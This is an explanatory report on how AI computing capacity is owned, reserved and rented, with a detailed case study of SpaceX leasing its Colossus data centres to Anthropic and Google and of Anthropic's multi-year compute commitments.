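# Reserving and leasing AI computing capacity: how rental markets affect who controls large-scale training and inference

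## How AI computing capacity is owned, reserved and rented

AI computing capacity, or compute, is the capacity to run the calculations behind AI models. It consists of specialised chips and the networking, power and buildings that keep them working. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and "GPU" here also refers to similar chips of other designs. Developers need compute for training, which produces or improves a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Few organisations can buy, house and power enough GPUs to do either at large scale, so many developers rent them. The usual unit of rental is the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour.

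Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five are the largest hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest clouds. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer firms whose main business is renting out GPUs.

A lab can be among the world's largest users of computing capacity while owning very little of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity in December 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and Anthropic's at about 1.2 million. (The H100, a GPU that NVIDIA announced in 2022, has become a common unit for comparing computing capacity.) Both labs rent almost all of their hardware from cloud companies, so what they can do with it depends on their contracts.

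### What a customer rents

Renting a GPU also means renting the equipment and software that support it. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes racks of GPUs with liquid cooling, storage, network equipment that carries up to 800 gigabits per second, and software that looks for failing machines before they delay a customer's work. At the end of 2025, the company ran 43 data centres with over 850 megawatts of active power. Power limits how many chips a site can run. NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking.

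The links between the chips determine what the customer can do with them. A large training run is a single calculation spread across thousands of GPUs. A model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model has to be split across several chips, which pass intermediate results back and forth. Many such groups of chips work on different portions of the training data. After each step, the groups combine the corrections they have computed, and in the standard method no group can continue until this exchange is complete.

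Suppose the corrections also come to 200 gigabytes. Sending them once takes about 0.4 seconds over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs in the same machine, which carries 900 gigabytes per second counting both directions. It takes 2 seconds over an 800-gigabit network link and about 27 minutes over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second. These times are illustrative, because real systems split the transfer up and overlap it with calculation, but the differences in link speed are real. Ten thousand GPUs in offices around a country would spend nearly all their time waiting for data, and all of them would be held up by the slowest. A cluster, meaning many GPUs with fast links between them, is therefore worth more than the same number of chips in separate places. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) stated without qualification that training large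 AI systems required chips in one location. Methods that exchange data less often have since made this less necessary.

Scattered GPUs suit inference better than training because each request is a separate calculation, and a model that fits on one machine can answer without communicating with others. But users expect immediate answers, and demand rises and falls through the day. A provider cannot load a model onto more machines fast enough to meet a sudden surge. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) explains that providers therefore size their fleets for the busiest hour and add a margin for forecasting errors.

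CoreWeave places smaller sites close to customers for inference and uses larger, denser ones for training, where distance from the user matters less. A training cluster can switch to serving a finished model, and CoreWeave markets its data centres partly on that flexibility, but a collection of small sites cannot easily take over a large training run. Big developers need both kinds of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research and development, which includes experiments as well as training.

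### Four powers over the same chips

Someone who buys a GPU and runs it at home owns it, uses it, can switch it off and knows what it is running. Renting divides these powers among more than one party.

The owner of AI chips can sell them or choose the next tenant when a lease ends. Owners can also have obligations to third parties. CoreWeave, for example, buys most of its equipment with loans backed by its customers' contracts. The user of the chips decides which model to train or serve. The owner and the user can differ even within one company. Google owns a very large fleet, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, gets only part of it. Outsiders do not know how large that part is, so Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

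Contracts differ most in the owner's right to take capacity back. Some let the owner reclaim a machine within minutes, while others give no such right until the lease ends. The right is also worth less if the owner cannot exercise it quickly. *Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes an organisation where recall from traditional pools of training chips was slow, even among its own business units. New chips often arrived days or weeks before the unit due to receive them could be charged for them, and because reclaiming chips took so long, no other unit could borrow them in the meantime. An internal market that put such capacity to use recovered on the order of hundreds of thousands of chips.

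Providers may recall computing capacity for commercial reasons. Heim and colleagues propose that "compute providers" (firms that make computing resources available for AI) also restrict or cut off customers who break rules on AI development.

That proposal depends on what a provider can see. At a minimum, it has billing records and basic technical data on how its hardware is running. Heim and colleagues argue that this is probably enough to tell a large training run from large-scale inference and to count the compute each uses. The provider can't tell what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, unless the customer gives it access to the code and data. The H100 can further limit what the provider sees because it offers "confidential computing", a hardware feature that isolates a workload from the rest of the system. Heim and colleagues suggest that,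 with more development, a customer might also use this technique to prove a specific fact about its workload without revealing anything else.

### Contracts and the cost of idle chips

Computing capacity cannot be stored. If nobody uses a GPU between two and three in the afternoon, the owner cannot sell that hour in the evening. The owner has still paid for the chip, which keeps drawing power while idle. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (2026) reports measurements in which a median of 51.6% of the energy for a request was fixed, regardless of how much text the model produced. The share rose to 79.1% on lightly loaded machines giving short answers. The paper also notes that a provider with commitments on response time must keep some capacity unsold in normal operation, so some of the idleness is necessary for good service. Under any form of rental, someone has to bear the cost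 of idle hours.

With **on-demand** capacity, the customer pays only for the hours it uses and can stop at any time. The provider loses money when chips sit idle, and the customer risks finding none available when it needs them.

A **reservation** sets capacity aside for one customer for a stated period. AWS, Amazon's cloud arm, offers short-term reservations called *Capacity Blocks for ML*. A customer can book a block of up to 64 machines as much as eight weeks ahead, and AWS places them close together on a fast network. The customer cannot cancel, move or split the block, and AWS starts shutting the machines down half an hour before the fixed end time. Google customers pay for the whole reserved period whether or not they use the machines, according to Google Cloud's *Capacity overview*.

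The duty to pay regardless of use is called **take-or-pay**. Reservations and take-or-pay overlap in practice, but a reservation gives the customer a claim on chips, while take-or-pay gives the provider a claim on money. CoreWeave's committed contracts contain both and run for about five years on average. At the end of 2025, they represented $60.7 billion in future revenue. The customer pays for idle chips for the whole term. The provider still bears the risk that a customer cannot pay, which can be considerable when it has few customers. At the start of 2025, a single customer accounted for 85% of CoreWeave's backlog of contracted revenue; by the end of the year, none accounted for more than 35%.

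**Spot** capacity is spare capacity sold at a steep discount, which the provider may withdraw at short notice. Cloud companies have sold it since 2009. AWS normally gives customers two minutes' warning, according to its *Spot Instance interruption notices*. The provider earns money on chips that would otherwise earn nothing. Spot capacity suits work with a deadline but no fixed starting time, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight. Google also sells Flex-start, an option between spot and a reservation. It needs no reservation and lasts for up to seven days, according to Google Cloud's *Choose a consumption option*.

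In a **sublease**, a customer rents out capacity that it has itself rented from a provider, if its contract allows this. The customer still owes the provider the full price and recovers whatever the subtenant pays. The provider's records show its own customer, and perhaps only that customer knows who the subtenant is. Some customers can instead sell a reservation outright. *No Reservations* (Ambati, Irwin and Shenoy, 2020) studied a marketplace where Amazon's customers could sell the remaining months of a reservation at a price they chose. Reserving ordinary cloud machines for one or three years cut their cost by up to 60%, but customers who needed less than they had forecast still had to pay for the reservation unless they could sell what remained of it.

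### How many chips an owner keeps

A company that owns GPUs and also develops models has to decide how many to keep for its own use before it knows how many it will need. Airlines have long faced this problem with seats, since holiday travellers book early at low fares and business travellers book late at high ones. The rule airlines use to decide how many seats to hold back for late bookings also applies to GPUs.

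Number the owner's GPUs 1, 2, 3 and so on. The *k*-th GPU will have work to do only if the owner's own need reaches *k*. Keeping it is therefore worth the probability of that event times the value of an hour of own use, *v*. Leasing it brings in the rental price, *r*, for certain. The owner keeps the *k*-th GPU if

P(own need ≥ *k*) × *v* > *r*

Suppose, for illustration, that an owner has 100,000 GPUs and values each hour of its own use of a GPU at $6. It will need between 40,000 and 100,000 GPUs, with every number in that range equally likely, so for any *k* in the range, the probability that it needs at least *k* GPUs is (100,000 − *k*) / 60,000. If the rental price is $3 an hour, the owner keeps a GPU only if the chance of needing it is above one half, so it keeps 70,000 and leases out 30,000. At $5, the chance must be above five sixths, so it keeps 50,000 and leases out 50,000.

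Under either choice, the owner may end up with idle GPUs or too few. With 70,000 GPUs in reserve, an average of 7,500 sit idle, and the owner falls short of what it could have used by an average of 7,500. At the higher rental price, it accepts a much larger shortage because it earns so much from renting GPUs out.

A right to recall leased chips changes the sum. Gallego, Kou and Phillips (2004), in *Revenue Management of Callable Products*, worked this out for cheap airline seats that the airline may buy back later at a pre-agreed price. For GPUs, let the recall price *p* cover a refund of the rent plus some compensation, and let it lie between *r* and *v*. Leasing the *k*-th GPU now earns *r*, and it earns a further *v* − *p* whenever the owner's need reaches *k* and the owner calls the chip back. Keeping the chip is better only if

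P(own need ≥ *k*) × *v* > *r* + P(own need ≥ *k*) × (*v* − *p*)

which simplifies to P(own need ≥ *k*) > *r* / *p*. The value of own use has dropped out and the recall price has taken its place. If chips rent for $3 and recalling one costs $4, the chance of needing a chip must be above three quarters for the owner to keep it, and the owner keeps 55,000. If recall costs no more than the refund, as with spot capacity, the owner holds back only the 40,000 that it is certain to need.

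| Illustrative terms | GPUs kept | GPUs leased | Average idle among those kept | Average own need unmet | Average value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 rent, no recall | 70,000 | 30,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 | $465,000 |
| $5 rent, no recall | 50,000 | 50,000 | about 800 | about 20,800 | $545,000 |
| $3 rent, recall at $4 | 55,000 | 45,000 | about 1,900 | 0 | $487,500 |

Gallego and colleagues prove that, for a given number of early sales, the option to recall never lowers the seller's revenue, because the seller uses it only when doing so raises revenue. Their result assumes that buyers accept the option without a discount. They note that this would change if buyers could resell, as renters of GPUs sometimes can. A tenant in the middle of a training run also stands to lose far more than a dollar an hour if the cluster is recalled. Suppose tenants therefore pay only $2.50 for recallable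 chips, while firm leases still bring $3 and the recall price stays at $4. The owner now does best to keep 62,500 chips, lease 22,500 with a right of recall and lease 15,000 firmly. The discount removes most of the benefit of recall, since the owner's revenue averages about $471,000 an hour, barely 1% more than without it.

The rule also makes no distinction between tenants, but an AI developer might. If it leases to a competitor and counts the competitor's progress as a cost of $1 per GPU-hour, a $3 rent is worth only $2 to it, and it keeps 80,000 GPUs instead of 70,000. The $6 figure is the hardest to know, because the value of own use depends on models that do not exist yet.

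### From FLOP to GPU-hours

Researchers and regulators measure training runs in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, whereas rental contracts deal in chips and hours. The conversion is

total FLOP = number of GPUs × peak speed × utilisation × time

where peak speed is in operations per second and utilisation is the fraction of that peak which the run actually achieves.

For most training, the relevant peak speed of an NVIDIA H100 is about 1,000 trillion (10^15) operations per second. NVIDIA's specification lists 1,979 trillion in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero. This speedup is not reliably available in ordinary training runs. When it announced the chip, NVIDIA (2022) gave preliminary figures of about 1,000 trillion without sparsity and 2,000 trillion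 with it.

Assuming 40% utilisation, each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that also appears in several legal thresholds, then needs 2.5 × 10^11 GPU-seconds, or about 70 million GPU-hours. With 100,000 H100s, it takes 29 days and costs a little over $200 million at the illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour. The same run would take 39 days at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%. Mistakenly using the H100's peak throughput with sparsity would halve the estimated GPU-hours.

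Utilisation falls short of 100% because chips wait for data from one another, slow down when they overheat, and break. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a scaling efficiency of 87% to 93% for data exchange among just eight H100s in one machine. It also compares two ways of rating a chip, one from its datasheet and one calibrated against actual performance. The two ratings differed by 10.5% for NVIDIA's H200 and by 74.2% for AMD's MI300X. Li, Liu and colleagues are promoting their own metering system, and they say that outsiders cannot reproduce the calibrated ratings from vendors' datasheets. Still, differences this large are a reason to treat any count of "H100-equivalents" as approximate.

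The same 70 million GPU-hours could come from 8,000 GPUs over a year, but a developer racing its competitors can seldom wait that long. It also cannot assemble the capacity from standard products. AWS limits each organisation to 256 machines in Capacity Blocks on any one date. Each machine has eight H100s, so the limit is 2,048 GPUs, which would take almost four years to complete the run at the same 40% utilisation. A developer that wants to train at this scale within weeks has to build its own cluster or negotiate a lease with one of the few companies that already have one.

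## SpaceX leases its Colossus data centres to Anthropic and Google

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, rents AI chips to companies whose models compete with its own. The business grew out of xAI, the developer of the Grok models, which built a data centre called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and first sold shares to the public in June. To do so, it had to file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so the main terms of its two best-known leases are public.

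SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the company's AI segment, which includes the social network X, lost $2.5 billion from operations in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $818 million. The segment also spent $7.7 billion on capital equipment that quarter. Much of the new capacity was at a second site, Colossus 2. SpaceX said in the first public version of its prospectus, filed on 20 May, that Grok 5 was being trained there (quoted in Willison, 2026). The older site, now usually called Colossus 1, was free for other uses.

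On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would lease all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs and over 300 megawatts of power. SpaceX's prospectus then showed that the agreements also covered part of Colossus 2. Google signed a lease on 5 June. Reflection AI, a smaller developer, followed later that month and will pay $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). By October, Anthropic had amended and extended its agreements, which were due to bring its monthly bill to about $3.1 billion.

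### The terms in the filings

The June prospectus lists Anthropic's fee as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, reduced in May and June while SpaceX brought the chips into service. The payments would total nearly $45 billion over the full term. In *SpaceX*, robonomics quotes the revised filing's count of about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites.

However, Anthropic had not committed to pay that much. According to the first version of the prospectus, either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. On 1 June, SpaceX added that this right began only after an initial period of three months. Either side could therefore give notice from about August and end the agreements by early November.

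Musk described the lease slightly differently in posts from late May. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes him calling it a "180-day lease with 90-day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". Read literally, this means neither side could give notice before early November or leave before the end of January 2027. His description matches the prospectus only if the 180 days include the notice period, since three months plus 90 days is about 180 days. He also wrote that SpaceX "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years" and might need the compute back.

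Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for roughly 110,000 NVIDIA GPUs, about $30.4 billion over 33 months, according to the filing quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. It pays a reduced fee during the ramp-up to the end of September. SpaceX had to provide all the chips by 30 September. If it still hadn't done so after a one-month grace period, Google could leave at once or keep what it had received and pay proportionately less, according to The Star's *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). SpaceX thus bore the risk of construction delays. Either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice, but according to Cape Fear Advisors that right starts only after 31 December 2026.

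The larger Anthropic figures come from Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October, which *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares with SpaceX's filings. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029. The monthly payment reaches about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The two sets of terms have non-cancellable periods that end in January and March 2027, after which cancellation requires 90 days' notice. The spending ceiling had risen from $84.5 billion in late September, according to *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting.

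The table compares each headline total with the amount due before the tenant could leave. The last column is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the monthly fee by the number of months before the earliest exit.

| Lease | Monthly fee | Headline total | Earliest exit by notice | Due before that exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion | about $45 billion | November 2026 | $5–7.5 billion |
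| Anthropic, October terms | about $3.1 billion | up to $120.5 billion | April to June 2027 | $12–22 billion from December 2026 |
| Google | $920 million | $30.4 billion | end of March 2027 | $5.5 billion |

SpaceX's accounts also suggest that much of the leases' full value was not firmly committed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the cloud agreements signed in the second quarter carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales. Over their full terms, the first Anthropic agreements and the Google lease would have brought in more than $70 billion. On the June terms, between $10.5 billion and $13 billion of that was firm, which is much closer to the reported figure. CoreWeave's take-or-pay contracts, by contrast, bind its customers for about five years on average.

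A further deal may overlap with Anthropic's. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors in September that an unnamed customer would pay $1.11 billion a month from 1 December. The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) describes the customer as new and mentions speculation that it is OpenAI. But Anthropic was still amending its agreements with SpaceX at the time. Its spending ceiling rose by $36 billion between the September report and the October filing, which is about 32 months of payments at $1.11 billion a month. This may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, adding the September deal to Anthropic's $3.1 billion would count the same money twice.

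### What a GPU-hour costs

The filings give monthly fees, and the hourly price follows from

price per GPU-hour = monthly fee / (number of GPUs × 730)

because an average month has 730 hours. Google's 110,000 GPUs provide about 80 million GPU-hours a month, so it pays $11.46 for each, or about $11.50.

Anthropic's hourly price per GPU depends on which GPUs are counted. Dividing $1.25 billion by the 220,000 GPUs in Anthropic's announcement gives $7.78, while dividing it by the 325,000 in the prospectus gives $5.27. The lower figure is better because the prospectus describes the $1.25 billion as payment for capacity at both sites, whereas Anthropic's announcement covered only Colossus 1 and gave no price.

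Even so, $5.27 is an average over different kinds of chip. Colossus 1 contains several generations of NVIDIA hardware, and Colossus 2 has newer chips. If the roughly 105,000 additional GPUs at Colossus 2 cost Anthropic $11 an hour each, close to Google's rate, they would account for about $1.16 million of the $1.71 million that Anthropic paid per hour. That would leave only about $2.50 an hour for each chip in Colossus 1. The actual split is not public, but because the chips differ, the two leases can't be compared on price alone.

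The October terms added about $1.85 billion to Anthropic's monthly bill. If all of that went to additional chips at $10 to $12 per chip per hour, it would rent roughly 210,000 to 250,000 of them. The number would differ if the companies also changed the price of the original capacity.

Google's price suggests that it is renting Blackwell chips, the NVIDIA generation that followed the H100 and H200. The market rate for an H200 was only about $6.50 an hour in November 2026. A Blackwell GPU has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity. At 40% utilisation, the rate assumed earlier for the H100, it does 10^15 useful operations per second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on Google's leased chips would then take

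10^26 / (110,000 × 10^15) ≈ 909,000 seconds, or about 10.5 days

and cost about $320 million in rent. At 30% utilisation it would take 14 days. If the chips were H100s, the run would take 26 days at 40% utilisation. All these times assume that SpaceX has linked the 110,000 GPUs closely enough to work on one calculation.

Google gave a different purpose for its lease. According to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*, a Google Cloud spokesperson called it "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, a platform for AI agents. Google was short of chips for inference even though it is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips.

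### Why SpaceX rented to its rivals

SpaceX's prospectus presents the leases as a way to earn money from unused capacity, but the company also plans to grow by selling compute. A fact sheet in SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026) lists "selling compute and selling intelligence" among the ways its AI business will make money. However, the registration statement describes owning infrastructure as an advantage that lets SpaceX train Grok faster and more cheaply than others. SpaceX gives up some of that advantage with every chip it leases to Anthropic, unless it could not have used the chip for Grok anyway.

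There is some evidence that Grok could not make full use of Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. Connection delays, an ageing network and mixed chip generations all made the site harder to use for Grok. Light takes about 80 microseconds to travel 10 miles through optical fibre, but only about one microsecond to travel 200 metres inside a building. These delays add up over a training run, and mixed chips slow it further.

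None of this matters much for inference, and Anthropic said the new capacity would directly serve Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers. The building could therefore be worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX.

Constantin presents the technical trouble, rather than surplus capacity, as the real reason. The two explanations are compatible, since chips that a company cannot use well are surplus to it. But trouble at Colossus 1 cannot explain why SpaceX also leased part of Colossus 2, where it was training Grok 5 on newer and more uniform hardware. Money is a more likely reason for that lease.

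The timing of the flotation supports this. Anthropic announced its lease two weeks before SpaceX published its prospectus, and Google's lease came a week before the final version. At the full rate, Anthropic's original fee was worth $3.75 billion a quarter, considerably more than the AI segment's first-quarter loss. Google owned about 5% of SpaceX, so it stood to gain from a successful share sale. Parekh (2026), whose newsletter is discussed below, goes further and credits the leases with making the flotation possible. The leases clearly improved the prospectus, but the flotation cannot have been the only motive, because SpaceX kept signing leases afterwards.

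Capacity available at short notice is also expensive. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites an HSBC estimate that SpaceX earns $22 million to $50 million a year per megawatt from the two leases. Five-year contracts at other companies bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. The top of HSBC's range is probably too high, because it equals Anthropic's original $15 billion a year divided by the 300 megawatts of Colossus 1, which would leave out the chips at Colossus 2. Even the bottom of the range is above the five-year rates.

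How quickly the rent pays for the data centres depends on whether their cost includes the chips. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2, taken from an earlier draft of the prospectus, and concludes that SpaceX could recover its investment in less than a month. That figure can hardly include the chips. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the full cost of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion per gigawatt, or $50 million per megawatt. On his figure and HSBC's range, SpaceX would need between one year and a little over two years of rent to recover its investment, before electricity and other running costs, while its tenants have committed only for months.

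SpaceX accepted that risk in return for the right to recall the chips. Musk wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". In the airline model described earlier, an owner who can recall capacity at no extra cost holds back only what it is certain to need and leases out the rest. The model roughly fits SpaceX, which told the SEC that either party could terminate without adverse contractual consequences, but recall takes 90 days and is possible only after an initial period. On the June terms, the Anthropic and Google leases covered about 435,000 GPUs. 凤凰网 reports that Musk aimed to have more than a million GPUs in Colossus 2 by the end of 2026. If he meets that target and Anthropic's October terms added the 210,000 to 250,000 chips estimated above, SpaceX will be renting out about half of its AI chips.

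Anthropic's motive is clearer. Demand for Claude had outgrown the hardware it could get, and most of its other large deals were for capacity that would arrive later. The 325,000 GPUs in the first SpaceX agreements increased Anthropic's compute by more than a quarter from Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, even if none of them was faster than an H100.

### Higher limits and higher revenue

Anthropic relaxed its usage limits on the day it announced the lease. It doubled how much subscribers could use Claude Code, its coding agent, in any five-hour period, and stopped reducing the limits of Pro and Max subscribers at busy times. It also raised the limits for developers who use its Opus models through the API, the interface for other companies' software. Anthropic attributed the changes to the SpaceX deal "along with our other recent compute deals". They took effect before all the chips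 at Colossus 1 were available, which suggests that Anthropic had been holding back some capacity until it could be sure of more.

For SpaceX, the effect on revenue was large and quick:

| Quarter of 2026 | AI segment revenue | AI segment operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0.82 billion | loss of $2.47 billion |
| Second | $2.56 billion | loss of $1.26 billion |
| Third | $7.56 billion | — |

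The cloud agreements contributed $1.6 billion of the segment's revenue in the second quarter. The third-quarter figure comes from *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). The whole company made an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter, after a loss of $143 million in the second.

Leases were the main cause of the rise, though SpaceX's agreed purchase of Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, also contributed. SpaceX expected to complete that purchase in the third quarter. According to SpaceX's accounts, 34.5% of third-quarter revenue, about $5.03 billion, came from a "Customer B". Cape Fear Advisors notes that Bloomberg later identified this customer as Anthropic, although SpaceX has not named it. All the cloud agreements together had brought in $1.6 billion in the second quarter, so Customer B's payments rose by at least $3.4 billion,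 or about two thirds of the segment's total increase.

### Returned chips and lower rents in November

In the last week of November 2026, several outlets reported that SpaceX had cut its rents and that Anthropic was giving back some of its chips. The reports were all based on a single note that the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis sent to clients on 24 November. Parekh (2026) gives the details in his newsletter piece *AI*.

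SpaceX cut its asking price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–$12. SemiAnalysis says large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid about that much, and the $11.46 rate derived from Google's filing falls within that range. The cut therefore removed a premium that smaller tenants had paid for scarce chips, but did not directly reduce SpaceX's income from its largest leases.

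Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, which are from the same generation as the H100 but have more memory. SpaceX is offering these chips to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23% below the market rate of $6.53. At $5, the cluster would rent for about $180 million a month, or 6% of the bill that Anthropic expected for December. That bill was rising steeply, so the decision looks more like a move to newer chips than a cutback in renting.

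The timing does not quite fit Anthropic's published terms. The first non-cancellable period ends in January 2027, and 90 days' notice from then would run into April. If a new tenant can have the H200s earlier, separate terms may cover those chips, or SpaceX and Anthropic may have agreed on an early return.

SemiAnalysis sees SpaceX's price cuts as one sign that the wider market is cooling. It says SpaceX cut prices early because most of its leases are short and many new NVIDIA chips will arrive in 2027, so it has reason to re-let idle hardware quickly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks. A few weeks of lower prices may not last, but they came just before the first dates on which SpaceX's largest tenants can give notice.

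### Who depends on whom

On 29 May, before the flotation, SEC staff asked SpaceX why it had not filed the Anthropic agreements themselves. A company normally has to file a contract if its business is "substantially dependent" on it. SpaceX replied that it was not dependent because either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, and because it could easily find other customers for the chips "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity", or use them for its own models.

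The first reason is weak because a right to leave is little evidence of how much damage leaving would do. In the third quarter, Customer B paid SpaceX $5.03 billion, and SpaceX's operating profit was $2.79 billion. Without those payments, and with costs unchanged, SpaceX would have had an operating loss of about $2.2 billion. Some costs would fall if chips stood idle, but SpaceX would still have paid for the hardware.

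The second reason was a good one in June, but it depends on the shortage, and the H200s are an early test of what happens when supply improves. SpaceX can apparently rent them out only below the market rate, or at least expects to need a discount. Falling prices also strengthen Google's bargaining position. Each dollar off the hourly rate would save it about $80 million a month, and from January it can threaten to leave unless SpaceX lowers the rent.

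In a shortage, the risk falls on the tenant. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace hundreds of thousands of GPUs, far more than any standard cloud product offers. Losing them would mean slower service or lower usage limits for Claude's users. Ninety days' notice is much less of a threat to training. On the assumptions above, Google's cluster could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP more than eight times in that period, so a tenant would usually have time to finish a run already under way.

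Anthropic has reduced its exposure to SpaceX by renting from several other companies. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have left the lease in early November. The October terms set longer non-cancellable periods, which prevent that until spring 2027 and oblige Anthropic to pay for just as long. Anthropic was more than doubling its spending with SpaceX when the two companies gave up some of the flexibility that Musk had asked for in May.

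Renting from a rival has a drawback even if the rival never ends the lease, because the rent helps to pay for the rival's next data centre. SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on capital equipment across all its businesses in the third quarter, and Customer B's payments were equal to about a quarter of that. SpaceX will also own Cursor, which competes with Claude Code, one of the products whose limits Anthropic raised with the help of SpaceX's chips. SpaceX is helping a rival too, because the more capacity it sells to Anthropic, the better Claude can compete with Grok.

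### What SpaceX can see and stop

The published terms cover fees, quantities, dates and termination. SpaceX has not filed the contracts that determine whether it may inspect its tenants' workloads or suspend a tenant that breaks certain rules.

A data centre's owner supplies power and cooling and keeps the network running, so it can tell how heavily its tenants use the machines and, if Heim and colleagues are right, whether they are training a large model. A competitor could use this information to follow the growth in demand for Claude or to guess that a new model was on the way. Encryption and confidential computing would make Anthropic's code, its users' requests and its models' parameters harder to reach, but neither company has said publicly how far the leases rely on these protections.

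SpaceX also physically controls the sites and could cut off a tenant in minutes, whatever the contract allows. Musk held about 82% of the company's votes after the flotation, so few people inside it could overrule him. The deterrent is mainly financial. At the December rate, SpaceX would lose about $100 million in rent for each day without Anthropic as a paying tenant, and Anthropic would probably sue. Other tenants would also have reason to look for a different landlord. SpaceX could instead end the lease by giving notice, without paying a contractual penalty or showing that Anthropic had done anything wrong.

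## Multi-year reservations by Anthropic and OpenAI

SpaceX could hand over chips within weeks because Colossus was already running. Much of the capacity that Anthropic and OpenAI will use later in the decade does not exist yet. They reserve it by signing contracts a year or more before the first machine is due. In July 2026, for example, the data-centre company TeraWulf reported that it had leased Anthropic about 401 megawatts for 20 years at a campus in Kentucky. TeraWulf will deliver the capacity in late 2027 and early 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

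In a typical deal, the developer promises to pay for a stated amount of capacity over several years. The supplier uses that promise to borrow money, or to justify spending its own, and then secures a site, electricity and chips. The supplier delivers the capacity in blocks, called tranches, and the developer usually starts paying for each block on delivery.

The developer therefore has to choose a quantity long before it knows what it will need. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that if the company reserves too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it reserves too much, its revenue may not cover the bills. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay if demand fell short.

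A variant of the airline rule from the first section shows how cautious that is. Suppose a developer can either reserve a GPU now at the multi-year price or wait and rent one at a higher short-term price if it turns out to need it. Reserving is cheaper if

P(needing the GPU) × short-term price > multi-year price

If short-term compute costs 50% more than reserved compute, the developer should reserve every GPU that it is at least two-thirds likely to need. If short-term compute costs just 11% more, the developer should reserve only the GPUs it is at least 90% likely to need. Anthropic says its short-term compute costs "significantly more" than compute bought under multi-year contracts, so by this rule it should probably reserve more than a 10th-percentile plan allows. But the rule does not account for the risk that a company that cannot pay its fixed bills may go bankrupt. Amodei's plan accepts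 a higher average cost to reduce that risk.

In 2026, demand far exceeded such a plan. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that Anthropic scrambled for capacity after the popularity of Claude Code and Cowork surprised the company.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) made many of the terms public on 26 October but left the total blank. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that an amendment on 2 November put the total at about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. A second amendment on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion, and the final prospectus repeats that figure.

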